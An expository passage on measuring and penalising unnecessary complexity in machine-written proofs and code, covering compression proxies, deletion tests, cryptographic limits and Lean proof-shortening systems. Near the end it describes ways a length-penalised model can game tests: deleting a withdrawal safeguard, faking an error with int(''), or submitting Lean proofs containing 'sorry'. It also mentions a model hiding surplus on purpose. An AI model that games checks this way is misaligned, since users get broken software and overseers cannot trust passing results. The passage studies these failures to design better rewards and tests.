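People seem to consider future uses when deciding what to save. Hernandez Cano and colleagues asked 60 participants to build a series of geometric patterns and let them save any intermediate pattern for reuse. The patterns they saved reflected what later tasks were likely to need, and algorithms for compressing past solutions could not reproduce this. A trainer could allow for future uses by adding up *C*<sub>R</sub> over all the outputs that one reader will see, counting each definition only once. Two uses of the 200-token lemma would then be enough to offset its length, but the trainer would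 have to predict whether the second use will occur.

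## Complexity measures that can be computed

A simplicity penalty needs a score that a computer can calculate for every model output. Nobody can compute *K*, and *C*<sub>R</sub> requires a list of everything the reader knows, so trainers have to use stand-ins.

### Codes as upper bounds

Some stand-ins are the lengths of lossless codes. Suppose an encoder turns *y* into a message of ℓ(*y*) bits and a decoder turns the message back into *y*. The decoder with the message attached is then a program that prints *y*, so for some constant *c*

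*K*(*y*) ≤ ℓ(*y*) + |decoder| + *c*

This is why any file compressor gives an upper bound on *K*, as *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) points out. The bound may be far too high, and no general method can determine by how much. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) shows that however long a computer searches for shorter programs, its estimate will still be too high by any chosen margin for infinitely many strings. So an output with a shorter code than another may still have a higher *K*.

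Vitányi also reports the surprising result that a fast algorithm can write a short list of candidate programs, at least one of which prints *y* and is almost as short as possible. But someone still has to find out which one it is, and some of the candidates may run forever.

### Tokens, tree nodes and paths

The simplest stand-in for *K* is a count of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses a tokenizer with 100,277 different tokens. A code could represent each one in a fixed 16.6 bits, so multiplying a text's token count by 16.6 gives an upper bound on *K* in bits. A token count gives every token the same weight, whether it belongs to a new argument or to the tenth copy of a licence notice.

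*Syntax-tree size* is the number of nodes in the tree that a parser builds from a program. If each name, number, set, operator, call and loop is one node, trial division has 11 nodes, Wilson's program has 10 and the table of primes has 171. Wilson's program has about a third fewer characters than trial division but only one fewer node. Comments and spacing add no nodes, and a long name counts the same as a short one, but copied code still counts in full.

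Thomas McCabe proposed *cyclomatic complexity* in 1976. For a function drawn as a flow chart with *N* boxes and *E* arrows, it is

*E* − *N* + 2

Cyclomatic complexity equals the number of two-way decisions in a program plus one. Code without branches scores 1 however long it is. The table of primes and Wilson's program both score 1, while trial division scores 2 if its loop counts as a decision. A penalty on cyclomatic complexity would therefore favour the table, which lists 168 numbers, over trial division, which applies the definition of a prime.

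### General compressors

The compression program gzip replaces strings that already appeared in the previous 32,768 bytes with pointers to the earlier copy, then gives frequent symbols shorter codes. A second copy of a licence notice adds only a few bytes to the compressed file if it is close enough to the first. But gzip can't make use of patterns that come from a calculation. A short program can print a million digits of π, but gzip compresses those digits almost entirely by using shorter codes, which it can do because only ten different symbols occur.

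Dehghani (2025), in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, describes such compressors as practical proxies for *K*. He distinguishes apparent randomness (high entropy) from true randomness (high *K*). The digits of π have high entropy but low *K*.

Compressors are also unsuitable for very short outputs. Every gzip file includes at least 18 bytes of header and checksum, which is almost as long as Wilson's entire program.

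### A language model's code length

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. The *code length* of an output under the model is

−Σ log₂ *p*(token | context)

If three successive tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their code length is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. *Arithmetic coding* turns these probabilities into a code. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then divides the first token's part among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on. Here the final interval has width 1/64, so a number with little more than six binary digits is enough to identify it.

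Language models compress text very well. Rinberg and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to compress a large set of chatbot conversations to 18 percent of the size they take up when every token is stored in the same number of bits. Gzip compressed the same tokens to only 77 percent, though it does better on ordinary text files.

The decoder also needs the model, so a bound on *K*(*y*) must include the model's size. Seven billion parameters at 16 bits each add 112 billion bits, which makes the bound useless for any ordinary output. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) leaves out the model's size when it reports that language models beat standard compressors. The code length alone still gives a useful bound on *K*(*y*|model), the complexity for someone who already has the model. But the decoder must reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, and Rinberg and colleagues warn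 that small numerical differences between computers can make decoding fail.

A trainer should penalise the total code length, not the average per token. *Perplexity*, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, is 2 raised to the power of that average. Suppose an answer has 10 tokens of 6 bits each, and the model adds 30 tokens of boilerplate at half a bit each. The total rises from 60 bits to 75, but the average falls from 6 bits to about 1.9, so a penalty on perplexity would reward the boilerplate.

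Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found this problem in practice. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, they report that repeating a passage lowers perplexity and that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones. Rinberg and colleagues saw the same effect when they asked a model to rewrite its solutions succinctly. The text became about four times shorter and its total code length roughly halved, but the number of bits per character rose. The rewrites had dropped predictable phrases such as "Therefore".

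### Familiar text counts as simple

Code length depends on what the scoring model learned in training, so familiar text receives a low score. Suppose a routine argument takes 60 tokens of 1 bit each, while an argument using a new idea proves the same result in 12 tokens of 8 bits each. The routine argument scores 60 bits and the new one 96, so a penalty on code length would favour the routine argument even though it is five times as long.

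An experiment by Rinberg and colleagues shows how much a model's familiarity with a topic affects compressed size. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B on conversations about particular topics and tested them on other conversations. For programming and technical topics, the compressed size fell from 28 percent to 10 percent. The test conversations were the same, so the entire drop came from the fine-tuning.

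Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, analysed more than two million papers published just after the training cutoffs of five open models. Papers whose abstracts had the highest perplexity were unusually common among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. In the humanities, by contrast, the least surprising work received the most praise and citations. Average review scores for about 8,000 conference papers barely rose with perplexity, so it is a poor guide to quality. But a penalty on perplexity would fall most heavily on a group of papers that includes many of the best scientific results.

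Specialised vocabulary causes a similar problem. *CCNet* (2019), a project that filtered web pages for training data, scored them with language models trained on Wikipedia. It reports that some valid text from expert forums scored badly because of its jargon, and the project chose not to remove pages based on their scores.

If the acceptance test is a language model, familiarity can count twice, once in the complexity measure and once in the test. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the models it tested as judges gave higher ratings to answers with lower perplexity, whether or not the judge had written them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own answers on a coding benchmark when it compared only answers with similarly low perplexity, so familiarity doesn't explain all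 of this bias.

Mild selection for low code length seems to do little harm to correctness. Rinberg and colleagues sampled up to ten answers to each of 90 competition mathematics problems and chose the most compressible. Accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of what random choice would give. They did not measure clarity, and they warn that such selection may favour terse or formulaic answers over longer explanations written to teach.

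### Restricted models and small programs

*Minimum description length* uses two-part descriptions like those behind sophistication, but someone first chooses a class of models simple enough to search. The score is the lowest value of

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*y*|*M*)

over all models *M* in the class, where *L* is the length of a description in bits. For a string of 1,000 bits, one could use a class with one model for each possible number of ones. If the string has 100 ones, stating that number takes about 10 bits and picking out the string takes about 464, for a total of 474. If the ones are in every tenth position, a short loop prints the string, but the score is still 474 because the class contains no periodic patterns.

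The method works well when the class fits the data. Vitányi cites a proof that the probability of an error greater than *k* bits falls exponentially with *k* if the data come from a known class of sources, but nobody has such a class for proofs or plans.

Another approach is to run very large numbers of tiny programs. Leonid Levin proved that, up to a constant, *K*(*y*) equals −log₂ of the probability that a random program prints *y*. The *coding theorem method* estimates this probability by running small Turing machines and counting how often each string appears. There are about 27 trillion such machines with five states and two symbols, and the method gives values only for very short strings. The *block decomposition method* extends it to a long string by cutting the string into blocks:

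BDM(*y*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> [CTM(*x*<sub>i</sub>) + log₂ *m*<sub>i</sub>]

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a distinct block, CTM(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is its estimated complexity, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is the number of times it occurs. A block that occurs 1,024 times adds only 10 bits more to the total than it would if it occurred once.

*Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles* (2018) gives a maximum block length of 12 bits, or one and a half characters of ordinary text. There are only 4,096 different blocks of that length. Once a file contains most of them, more text raises the score only through the logarithms of the block counts, so the method is barely sensitive to surplus in a long output.

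The method also counts the complexity of related blocks, such as a block and its mirror image, separately. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation*, propose a version that describes one block in terms of another when this gives a shorter description. They prove that finding the best set of such descriptions is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm can always find it.

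Vitányi's more basic objection is that Levin's theorem holds only up to a constant, which he expects to be much larger than 100 bits, while the complexities under study are below about 20 bits. He concludes that the method is only suggestive. That seems a serious problem for using the scores as estimates of *K*, although they could still be useful for ranking short strings.

The table shows roughly how much each measure rises when a model adds different kinds of material to a long program. The table omits minimum description length, which depends entirely on the chosen class.

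| Measure | Comments that restate the code | Copied functions | Rare names | Needless wrappers | Pseudorandom text in a string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | Large | Large | Small | Large | Large |
| Syntax-tree size | None | Large | None | Large | One node |
| Cyclomatic complexity | None | Same as the originals | None | One per wrapper | None |
| gzip | Medium | Small | Small | Small | Large |
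| Language-model code length | Small | Small | Large at first use | Small | Large |
| Block decomposition | Small | Small | Small | Small | Small |
| *K* | Medium | Small | Small | Small | Small |

### The deletion test

A trainer can also look for unnecessary parts directly. The *deletion test* removes one part of an output, reruns the acceptance test, and leaves that part out if the output still passes. It repeats this until removing any single remaining part makes the output fail.

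Programmers use an automated version called *delta debugging* to simplify inputs that make a program crash. The acceptance test is whether the program still crashes. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes an algorithm that tries to remove large pieces first and moves on to smaller ones when that fails. In one example, it reduced the HTML tag `<SELECT NAME="priority" MULTIPLE SIZE=7>`, which crashed the Mozilla browser, to `<SELECT>`.

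Zeller calls the result *1-minimal*, meaning that no single part can be dropped, but it may still be far from the shortest. In the program `n in {2,3,5,7,11,…,997}`, the deletion test can remove only the space before the opening brace, which Python doesn't need. Dropping any digit or comma would remove at least one prime from the set. The remaining table of primes is still far longer than trial division. Larger deletions wouldn't help, because trial division contains symbols that the table doesn't have.

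Deletion may miss even surplus that it could remove. Suppose a program adds 1 to *n* on one line and subtracts 1 on the next. Removing either line breaks the program, but removing both does not. Deletion would reliably reach the smallest remaining version if a failed output could never pass again after further removals. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists this as one of three assumptions, and the two cancelling lines violate it. Without such assumptions, someone might have to test every combination of parts, and an output with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ combinations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *WDD* that finding the smallest version is NP-complete.

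Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models* how much surplus code remains after deletion. They started with 30 C programs that trigger compiler bugs, averaging 47,306 tokens. A tool that removes parts of the syntax tree reduced the average to 254 tokens. An AI agent then rewrote the programs and reduced it to 82, so at least two-thirds of what the tool left was gratuitous.

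In one case the agent cut a program from 109 tokens to 49. It worked out that one variable always had the value 165, which made a condition redundant, and it merged three other variables into one. The agent could also temporarily lengthen a program, for example by writing out a loop step by step, if this might allow larger cuts later. However, for 3 of the 30 programs, an older tool called C-Reduce found a shorter version.

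The deletion test will remove anything the acceptance test doesn't check, including every comment, every error message and every safeguard against inputs that the test suite never tries.

### Surplus that no fast test can find

Better stand-ins can't remove every error if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. A proof that they exist would also show that P ≠ NP.

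If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators. For a generator *G* with a random seed *s* of *k* bits, the definition that Finzi and colleagues use requires every fast test *D* to satisfy

|Pr[*D*(*G*(*s*)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*u*) = 1]| < ε(*k*)

where *u* is a truly random string of the same length as *G*(*s*), and ε(*k*) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of *k*.

Suppose a program contains a million bits that such a generator produced from a 256-bit seed. Their *K* is at most a few thousand bits, yet no fast compressor can shorten them noticeably. Almost no truly random string can be shortened by more than 10 bits, so a compressor that regularly shortened the generator's strings by more than that could distinguish them from random strings.

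Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that this connection goes both ways. Their theorem concerns *K*<sup>t</sup>, the time-limited version of *K*, with a limit of *t*(*n*) steps for *n*-bit strings. For every polynomial *t*(*n*) ≥ (1 + ε)*n*, with ε > 0 fixed, one-way functions exist if and only if *K*<sup>t</sup> is *mildly hard on average*. This means that, for some polynomial *p*, every fast randomised algorithm fails to compute *K*<sup>t</sup> for at least a fraction 1/*p*(*n*) of *n*-bit strings, once *n* is large enough.

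One half of the proof constructs a candidate one-way function. It takes a number ℓ and a string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for *t*(*n*) steps, and returns ℓ and the program's output. This function is easy to compute, but anyone who could invert it could find *K*<sup>t</sup>(*y*) by trying to invert (1, *y*), then (2, *y*), and so on until one has a valid input. So if *K*<sup>t</sup> is hard to compute, the function must be hard to invert. The other half uses pseudorandom generators, because an algorithm that computed *K*<sup>t</sup> well enough could recognise their outputs.

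The theorem still allows good estimates for most strings. For at least 99.9 percent of 1,000-bit strings, guessing 1,000 is right to within about 10 bits, apart from a small constant. Liu and Pass show that if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can do much better than this guess. Estimation is difficult for the rare strings that have a hidden short description.

### Hidden surplus in programs

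Surplus in a program's behaviour can be just as hard to recognise. Let *G* be a secure pseudorandom generator that turns 256-bit seeds into 512-bit strings, and suppose a program returns `G(x)==r` for some fixed 512-bit constant `r`. If `r` was chosen at random, then almost certainly no seed produces it, so the program always returns "false" and everything else in it is gratuitous. If `r` is instead *G*(*s*) for a secret seed *s*, the program returns "true" for *s*, and any replacement must do the same. No fast method can determine whether the program is almost entirely surplus, because that would require telling a pseudorandom string from a random one.

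Results on *program obfuscation* extend this to all programs. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs have the same length and give the same result for every input, no fast test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

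Suppose someone pads a short program with comments until it is as long as a convoluted program that does the same job, then obfuscates both. A fast simplifier can do no better on the first than on the second, because otherwise its results would reveal which was which. Only the person who did the padding, who still has the short version, can count on recovering it.

These limits may not apply to most of what models write. The examples depend on a deliberately planted secret, such as a seed, while ordinary surplus is things like copied code, wrappers and roundabout arguments. Vitányi similarly assumes that a good compressor can find most of the regularities in natural data. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if near-optimal compression is hard on average for some distribution that a fast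 program can sample. The result does not imply that proofs or programs written by AI systems follow such a distribution.

The evidence from real outputs is fairly encouraging. In both the C programs and the first Riemann proof, an AI system that could rewrite the whole output removed surplus that simple deletion could not. A model that hid surplus on purpose would be a harder case, as would obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can locate.

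## Shortening machine-written proofs and code

Lean proofs offer the cleanest test of whether a simplicity penalty removes only what a task doesn't need. Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is correct, so any shorter proof it accepts still proves the whole theorem. Machine-written proofs also contain plenty that can be removed, because developers have mostly rewarded AI provers for correctness alone. For example, Seed-Prover solved the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in 4,357 lines of Lean, with 16 times as many characters as the same solution in ordinary mathematical prose.

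In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to shorten machine-written proofs without human examples. The model has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### How ProofOptimizer works

For a theorem *s*, the goal is the proof with the fewest tokens:

*p*\* = argmin { |*x*| : *x* proves *s* }

The length of *p*\* in tokens is the necessary complexity of the task, with Lean as the acceptance test. The token count ignores comments and line breaks, and a long name adds no more to it than a short one.

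A linter first deletes every tactic that has no effect on what remains to be proved. This shortened proofs by an average of 9.2 percent on miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems, and by 7.4 percent on PutnamBench, whose problems come from a harder competition for university students. The model then shortens the proofs further. Gu and colleagues collected 145,000 machine-written proofs for it to practise on and trained it in two ways.

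In *expert iteration*, the model writes four shorter versions of each proof, Lean rejects the incorrect ones, and the shortest correct version becomes the starting point for the next round. The model then trains on pairs of long and short proofs. Gu and colleagues kept only pairs in which the proof shrank by at least 20 percent, so that the model would learn substantial simplifications.

In reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for turning a proof *x* into a proof *y*:

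*R*(*x*, *y*) = (|*x*| − |*y*|)/|*x*|

if Lean accepts *y* and *y* is no longer than *x*, and 0 otherwise. Cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 50 earns 0.75. Unlike a plain length penalty, this reward never ranks a short wrong proof above a correct one.

With a single attempt per proof, the model cut linted miniF2F proofs by 64 percent on average after reinforcement learning, compared with 49 percent after expert iteration. But reinforcement learning also made the model's attempts more alike. With 32 attempts at each PutnamBench proof, the best result was a 21 percent cut after reinforcement learning and a 26 percent cut after expert iteration.

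Gu and colleagues therefore used the expert-iteration model for their main results. In each of the first six rounds, the model wrote 64 shorter versions of a proof, and the shortest correct one became the input for the next round. They then ran two more rounds with 1,024 attempts each. They also tried having a larger model repair the failed attempts, but the repaired proofs were often longer than the originals.

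### How much shorter the proofs became

| Proofs | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (average of 194) | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench (average of 75) | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |
| 2025 Olympiad, problem 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% |
| 2025 Olympiad, problem 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% |
| 2025 Olympiad, problem 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% |
| 2025 Olympiad, problem 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% |

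The first two percentages are averages of the reductions for individual proofs. The total token count fell by less, 78 percent on miniF2F and 45 percent on PutnamBench, because long proofs were harder to shorten.

One miniF2F problem is to prove that *abc* = −56, given the equations 3*a* + *b* + *c* = −3, *a* + 3*b* + *c* = 9 and *a* + *b* + 3*c* = 19. The original proof has 214 tokens. It shows that *b* = *a* + 6 and *c* = *a* + 11, then finds each of the three values, with a separate argument for every step. The shortened proof has 11 tokens. It states that *a* = −4 and leaves the rest to Lean's automation. The proof for a Putnam problem that expresses 22/7 − π as an integral went from 1,097 tokens to 76.

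These reductions are lower bounds on gratuitous length. At least 1,021 of those 1,097 tokens were unnecessary, and some of the remaining 76 may be too. The bounds are probably loose for the Olympiad proofs, because Seed-Prover had divided each proof into between 14 and 88 smaller theorems, and Gu and colleagues kept every theorem's statement and shortened only its proof. They therefore couldn't save length by dropping or reorganising the smaller theorems. More computing also kept helping. On PutnamBench, the last two rounds used more attempts and reduced the average from 969 tokens to 811.

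### Shorter but slower

Most of the shortened proofs also took Lean less time to check. Of the 75 PutnamBench proofs, 50 became more than 10 percent faster. But a few became much slower, because the model had replaced a good method with brute force.

One theorem states that if two positive whole numbers *m* and *n* have a greatest common divisor of 8 and a least common multiple of 112, then *m* + *n* is at least 72. The original and shortened proofs both use *mn* = 896 and suppose that *m* + *n* is less than 72, so neither number can exceed 71. The original tries a fast arithmetic tactic on each of the 71 possible values of *m*, which rules out all but 28 and 32. It then goes through the values of *n* for only those two. The shortened proof omits the fast tactic and goes through all 5,041 pairs, so it takes 74.6 seconds to check instead of 4.9.

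Another theorem is about a sequence in which each term is 1 more than the previous one. It states that if 98 consecutive terms add up to 137, the sum of every second one of them, starting with the second, is 93. The original proof derives a general formula for the terms. The shortened one rewrites both sums with a single rule and lets Lean finish. In *Expanded Universe*, betaveros explains that in a similar machine-written proof, this rule splits off one term at a time until Lean has written out lists of 98 and 49 terms. Shortening the proof increased the checking time from 0.9 seconds to 10.8.

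A penalty on tokens gives a model no reason to keep a step that only saves time. Gu and colleagues repeated the procedure, replacing tokens with *heartbeats*, Lean's count of the work it does. On miniF2F this eliminated the short but slow proofs, and the number of proofs that became more than 50 percent faster rose from 56 to 81. The proofs still became 81 percent shorter, compared with 88 percent with tokens, so most of the reduction in length did not depend on slower methods.

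### Later systems

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, started from the same proofs but did not retrain the language model. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash a searchable collection of 9,237 strategies for rewriting proofs. The system shortened miniF2F proofs by 88.4 percent and PutnamBench proofs by 70.4 percent. ProofOptimizer had shortened the PutnamBench proofs by only 57.2 percent, so many of its shortened proofs must still have contained surplus.

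When Lean Refactor aimed only to shorten proofs, the problem of slow proofs got worse. The relative checking time of miniF2F proofs doubled on average, mainly because a few proofs became many times slower. Lu and colleagues then had the system favour strategies that had previously sped up checking, and checking time fell by 30 percent instead.

The system also shortened human-written research proofs, including those in Terence Tao's Lean companion to his analysis textbook, by 20 to 34 percent. People may include less unnecessary material than AI provers do, but research proofs also depend on many other results in the same project, which makes simplifications harder to find.

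Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, describe an entry to a competition that scores length and checking cost together. If the original proof has *L*₀ tokens and takes *H*₀ heartbeats, a new proof with *L* tokens and *H* heartbeats scores

*S* = ⅓ [100(1 − *L*/*L*₀) + 100(1 − *H*/*H*₀) + 100 *c*/*k*]

where *c*/*k* is the share of the other listed versions of Lean that accept the proof. An OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed rewrites, and the system kept a new version only if its score was higher. With about $3 of computing per proof, it made 60 proofs 80 percent shorter and 83 percent cheaper to check on average.

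A joint score penalizes slowness but can still favor a slower proof. One physics proof went from 12 tokens to 6 while its heartbeats rose by 20 percent. The shorter version scored 43, compared with 33 for the original, so the system accepted it.

The largest savings came from finding a different argument. One Putnam problem concerns a collection of subsets of a finite set. Every two subsets in the collection overlap, and no other subset overlaps all of them. The task is to prove that the collection contains exactly half of all subsets. The model replaced a proof of 294 lines and 1,754 tokens with a 27-token proof that applies a more general theorem already in Mathlib. An optimiser that makes only local edits, much like the deletion test, never finds a different argument of this kind. On a set of practice problems, that optimiser raised the average score from 33 to 44, while the model reached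 about 92.

Like wrapped length, the count of 27 tokens leaves out Mathlib's proof of the theorem, so some of the measured reduction comes from citing an argument instead of writing it out. But Lu and colleagues report that 42 to 67 percent of their shortened proofs, depending on the collection, rely on fewer other results than the originals did.

Rao and colleagues also shortened a proof of the problem about 22/7 − π. They cut it from 1,084 tokens, by a slightly different count, to 76, the same length ProofOptimizer had reached a year earlier with a much weaker model. This may mean that 76 is close to the minimum. But their system also optimized for fewer heartbeats, and they report that larger budgets kept improving scores in general.

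Shortening also works on older kinds of automated reasoning. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) minimises proofs that one algebraic law implies another. Most of these proofs were already short, and the average fell from 6.6 steps to 4.5. The best method shortened the 117 proofs with at least 15 steps by an average of 57 percent, and one proof went from 151 steps to 10.

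### Intermediate claims that save nothing

Rewriting a proof reveals unnecessary material only when someone finds a shorter proof. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) looked for such material by comparing each proof with a version that has no intermediate claims. He analysed 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, using the full proofs that Lean checks rather than the text the model wrote.

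An intermediate claim in a proof, like a lemma in a library, usually saves space only if it is used more than once. Aryal found that intermediate claims make 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13 percent of the proofs in Mathlib.

He also estimated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece once and reused it. OpenAI's proofs achieve 31 percent of this possible saving and Mathlib's achieve 73 percent. Automation explains part of the gap, because an automated tactic can generate long and repetitive proofs. Among proofs that use no automated tactics, the figures are 55 percent for OpenAI and 86 percent for Mathlib.

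Automation also accounts for most of the extra length of OpenAI's proofs. Once Aryal excluded automation, the proofs were no more compressible than Mathlib's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI system, since Mathlib's maintainers review and edit contributions before accepting them. A human mathematician's first draft might look more like OpenAI's proofs.

An intermediate claim can make a proof longer but help someone read or maintain it. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to reduce a proof's length, reduce the number of lemmas it names, and increase the number of independent steps it contains. The third model turned a one-line proof about two systems of logic into a much longer one with two named intermediate claims. A length penalty would reward the reverse change. Ahuja and colleagues describe all three measures as proxies and don't claim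 that maintainers would prefer the results.

### Simplifying a research result

Competition problems have known solutions, so a textbook often has a shorter argument. In October 2026 researchers began simplifying an AI result that had no earlier proof to compare it with. The result concerns two problems. *3SUM* is the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. *All-pairs shortest paths* is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of *n* points. The textbook methods take about *n*² steps for 3SUM and *n*³ for all-pairs shortest paths. For decades nobody had lowered either exponent, and many results in computer science relied on the assumption that nobody could.

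In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified, strengthened and extended an algorithm that Claude discovered. They obtained running times of *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> for 3SUM and *n*<sup>2.9995</sup> for APSP. For a billion numbers, the 3SUM algorithm saves less than 2 percent compared with quadratic time, even ignoring constant factors, so the result matters for theory but not for practice.

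The core of the algorithm multiplies two matrices but computes only a chosen set of entries in the result. The two researchers say they kept this core when they simplified the algorithm, though with a different presentation and different parameters. They built on it to cover more problems, including versions of 3SUM and shortest paths with real numbers.

Within two weeks, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a simpler argument. Karingula and Lovett directed a large group of AI agents to search for alternative proofs, then refined the result with ChatGPT. They proved only that some improvement exists and did not try to optimise the exponents. They also replaced part of the analysis with an explicit rule for multiplying matrices and a way of counting the entries that each step requests.

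They kept the idea of computing only the chosen entries, and an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published in 1981. In their version it reads

Σ<sub>j=1..3</sub> [(*x*₁ + *p*<sub>j</sub>)(*y*<sub>j</sub> + *q*<sub>j</sub>) + (*x*₂ − *p*<sub>j</sub>)*y*<sub>j</sub>] − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃) = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂

where *p*₃ = 0 and *q*₃ = −*q*₁ − *q*₂. The right-hand side is the entry to compute. Computing it this way looks wasteful, since it takes seven multiplications instead of two. But the identity holds for any values of *x* and *y*, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that each of the six products inside the sum serves *k* different entries. The algorithm then needs only 6/*k* shared products per entry, plus the one that it subtracts. With *k* = 81, that is one shared product for every 13 or 14 entries. Applied repeatedly to blocks of large matrices, this sharing saves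 enough work to lower the exponent.

How much of the first paper was gratuitous depends on the task. Any improvement refutes the belief that nobody can lower the exponents, so for that task the work behind the sharper bounds is unnecessary. But if the task is to solve 3SUM in *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps, the simplified proof is not enough. The simplified proof also cites a step of the shortest-paths argument from Alman and Vassilevska Williams instead of proving it again, so their paper is now part of its library.

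Another October paper, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026), removes the matrix multiplication that both earlier versions had kept. An idea may therefore be unnecessary even if experts kept it through two rounds of simplification.

### Code and incomplete tests

Few programs have an acceptance test as strict as Lean's kernel. Most have a test suite, which checks the program's output on a small selection of inputs.

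Coding models write more code than they need to. Alvarez Vecino lists several causes from his own experience. A model may overlook an existing function and write a second copy, optimise code before anyone needs it to be fast, or guard against cases that can't occur. The library-building system Librarian and the agent that rewrote C programs both removed much unnecessary code, but their tests were undemanding. Contest solutions receive only valid input, and the C programs only had to keep triggering a compiler bug. Software that people rely on has to do many things that its tests don't check.

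Some of the guards that Alvarez Vecino complains about protect against inputs that can never occur, and others protect against inputs that are rare but disastrous. If the test suite includes neither kind of input, deleting either kind of guard leaves every test result unchanged, so the results can't be used to tell which guards are necessary.

Suppose a model writes this function for withdrawing money from an account:

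```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount <= 0:
        raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
    if amount > balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    remaining = balance - amount
    return remaining
```

The three tests check that withdrawing 30 from 100 leaves 70, withdrawing 50 from 50 leaves 0, and withdrawing 20 from 10 raises a `ValueError`. A passing program scores 1 minus 0.01 per line.

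The function above has seven lines and scores 0.93. The variable `remaining` is unnecessary, and returning `balance - amount` directly raises the score to 0.94. Deleting the check for a positive amount removes two more lines and raises the score to 0.96, twice the gain from removing the unnecessary variable. All three tests still pass, but a customer who withdraws −30 from an account with 100 now has 130.

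An even shorter version has two lines and scores 0.98:

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    return balance - amount if amount <= balance else int("")
```

Python can't turn an empty string into a number, so `int("")` raises the `ValueError` that the third test requires. A customer with too little money would see a message about an "invalid literal for int()".

By these three tests, the safeguard and the helpful message are both gratuitous, so the penalty works as intended and the acceptance test is at fault. A fourth case, in which withdrawing −30 must raise an error, would make the safeguard necessary. The model can pass it by changing the condition to `0 < amount <= balance`, which adds four characters. The misleading message will remain until someone writes a test for it too.

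A trainer can also run the original and the shortened program on thousands of random inputs and require the same results. That would probably catch the negative withdrawal. But the shortened program would then have to reproduce everything the original does, including its mistakes. This test would also have rejected the simpler payment system that Alvarez Vecino's company chose, because the two systems behave differently for customers in India.

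Even in Lean, compiling doesn't rule out this kind of shortcut, because a file can compile with the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, although Lean issues a warning. Rao and colleagues found that one automated tactic suggests a proof containing `sorry` when it fails. Such a proof would have ranked best, so their system rejects any candidate that contains `sorry` or alters the theorem's statement. Gu and colleagues ran a separate program to confirm that their shortened Olympiad proofs still proved the original theorems.

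## What length penalties cost in accuracy

The systems that shortened Lean proofs worked on finished proofs, and a shortened version that failed the check did no harm. But most published experiments with length penalties count every token a model writes, including its reasoning trace, and shortening the trace can make the model worse at solving the problem.

### Written tokens as computation

A language model passes each token through the same fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before writing the next one. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use it in later steps. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that reasoning models' gains come from longer texts rather than deeper computation per token.

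Some problems provably need long traces, at least under simplified assumptions about how language models work. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that while a model produces one token, only a fixed amount of information can pass from the earlier part of the text to the later part, wherever the text is divided. One task is to decide whether a string of *n* zeros and ones has more ones than zeros. If the trace is too short, there are two strings with different answers for which the same information passes forward at every step. The model then writes the same trace and answer for both, so it gets one of them wrong. The trace therefore has to grow at least in proportion to *n*. The paper proves similar bounds for two other tasks, including deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

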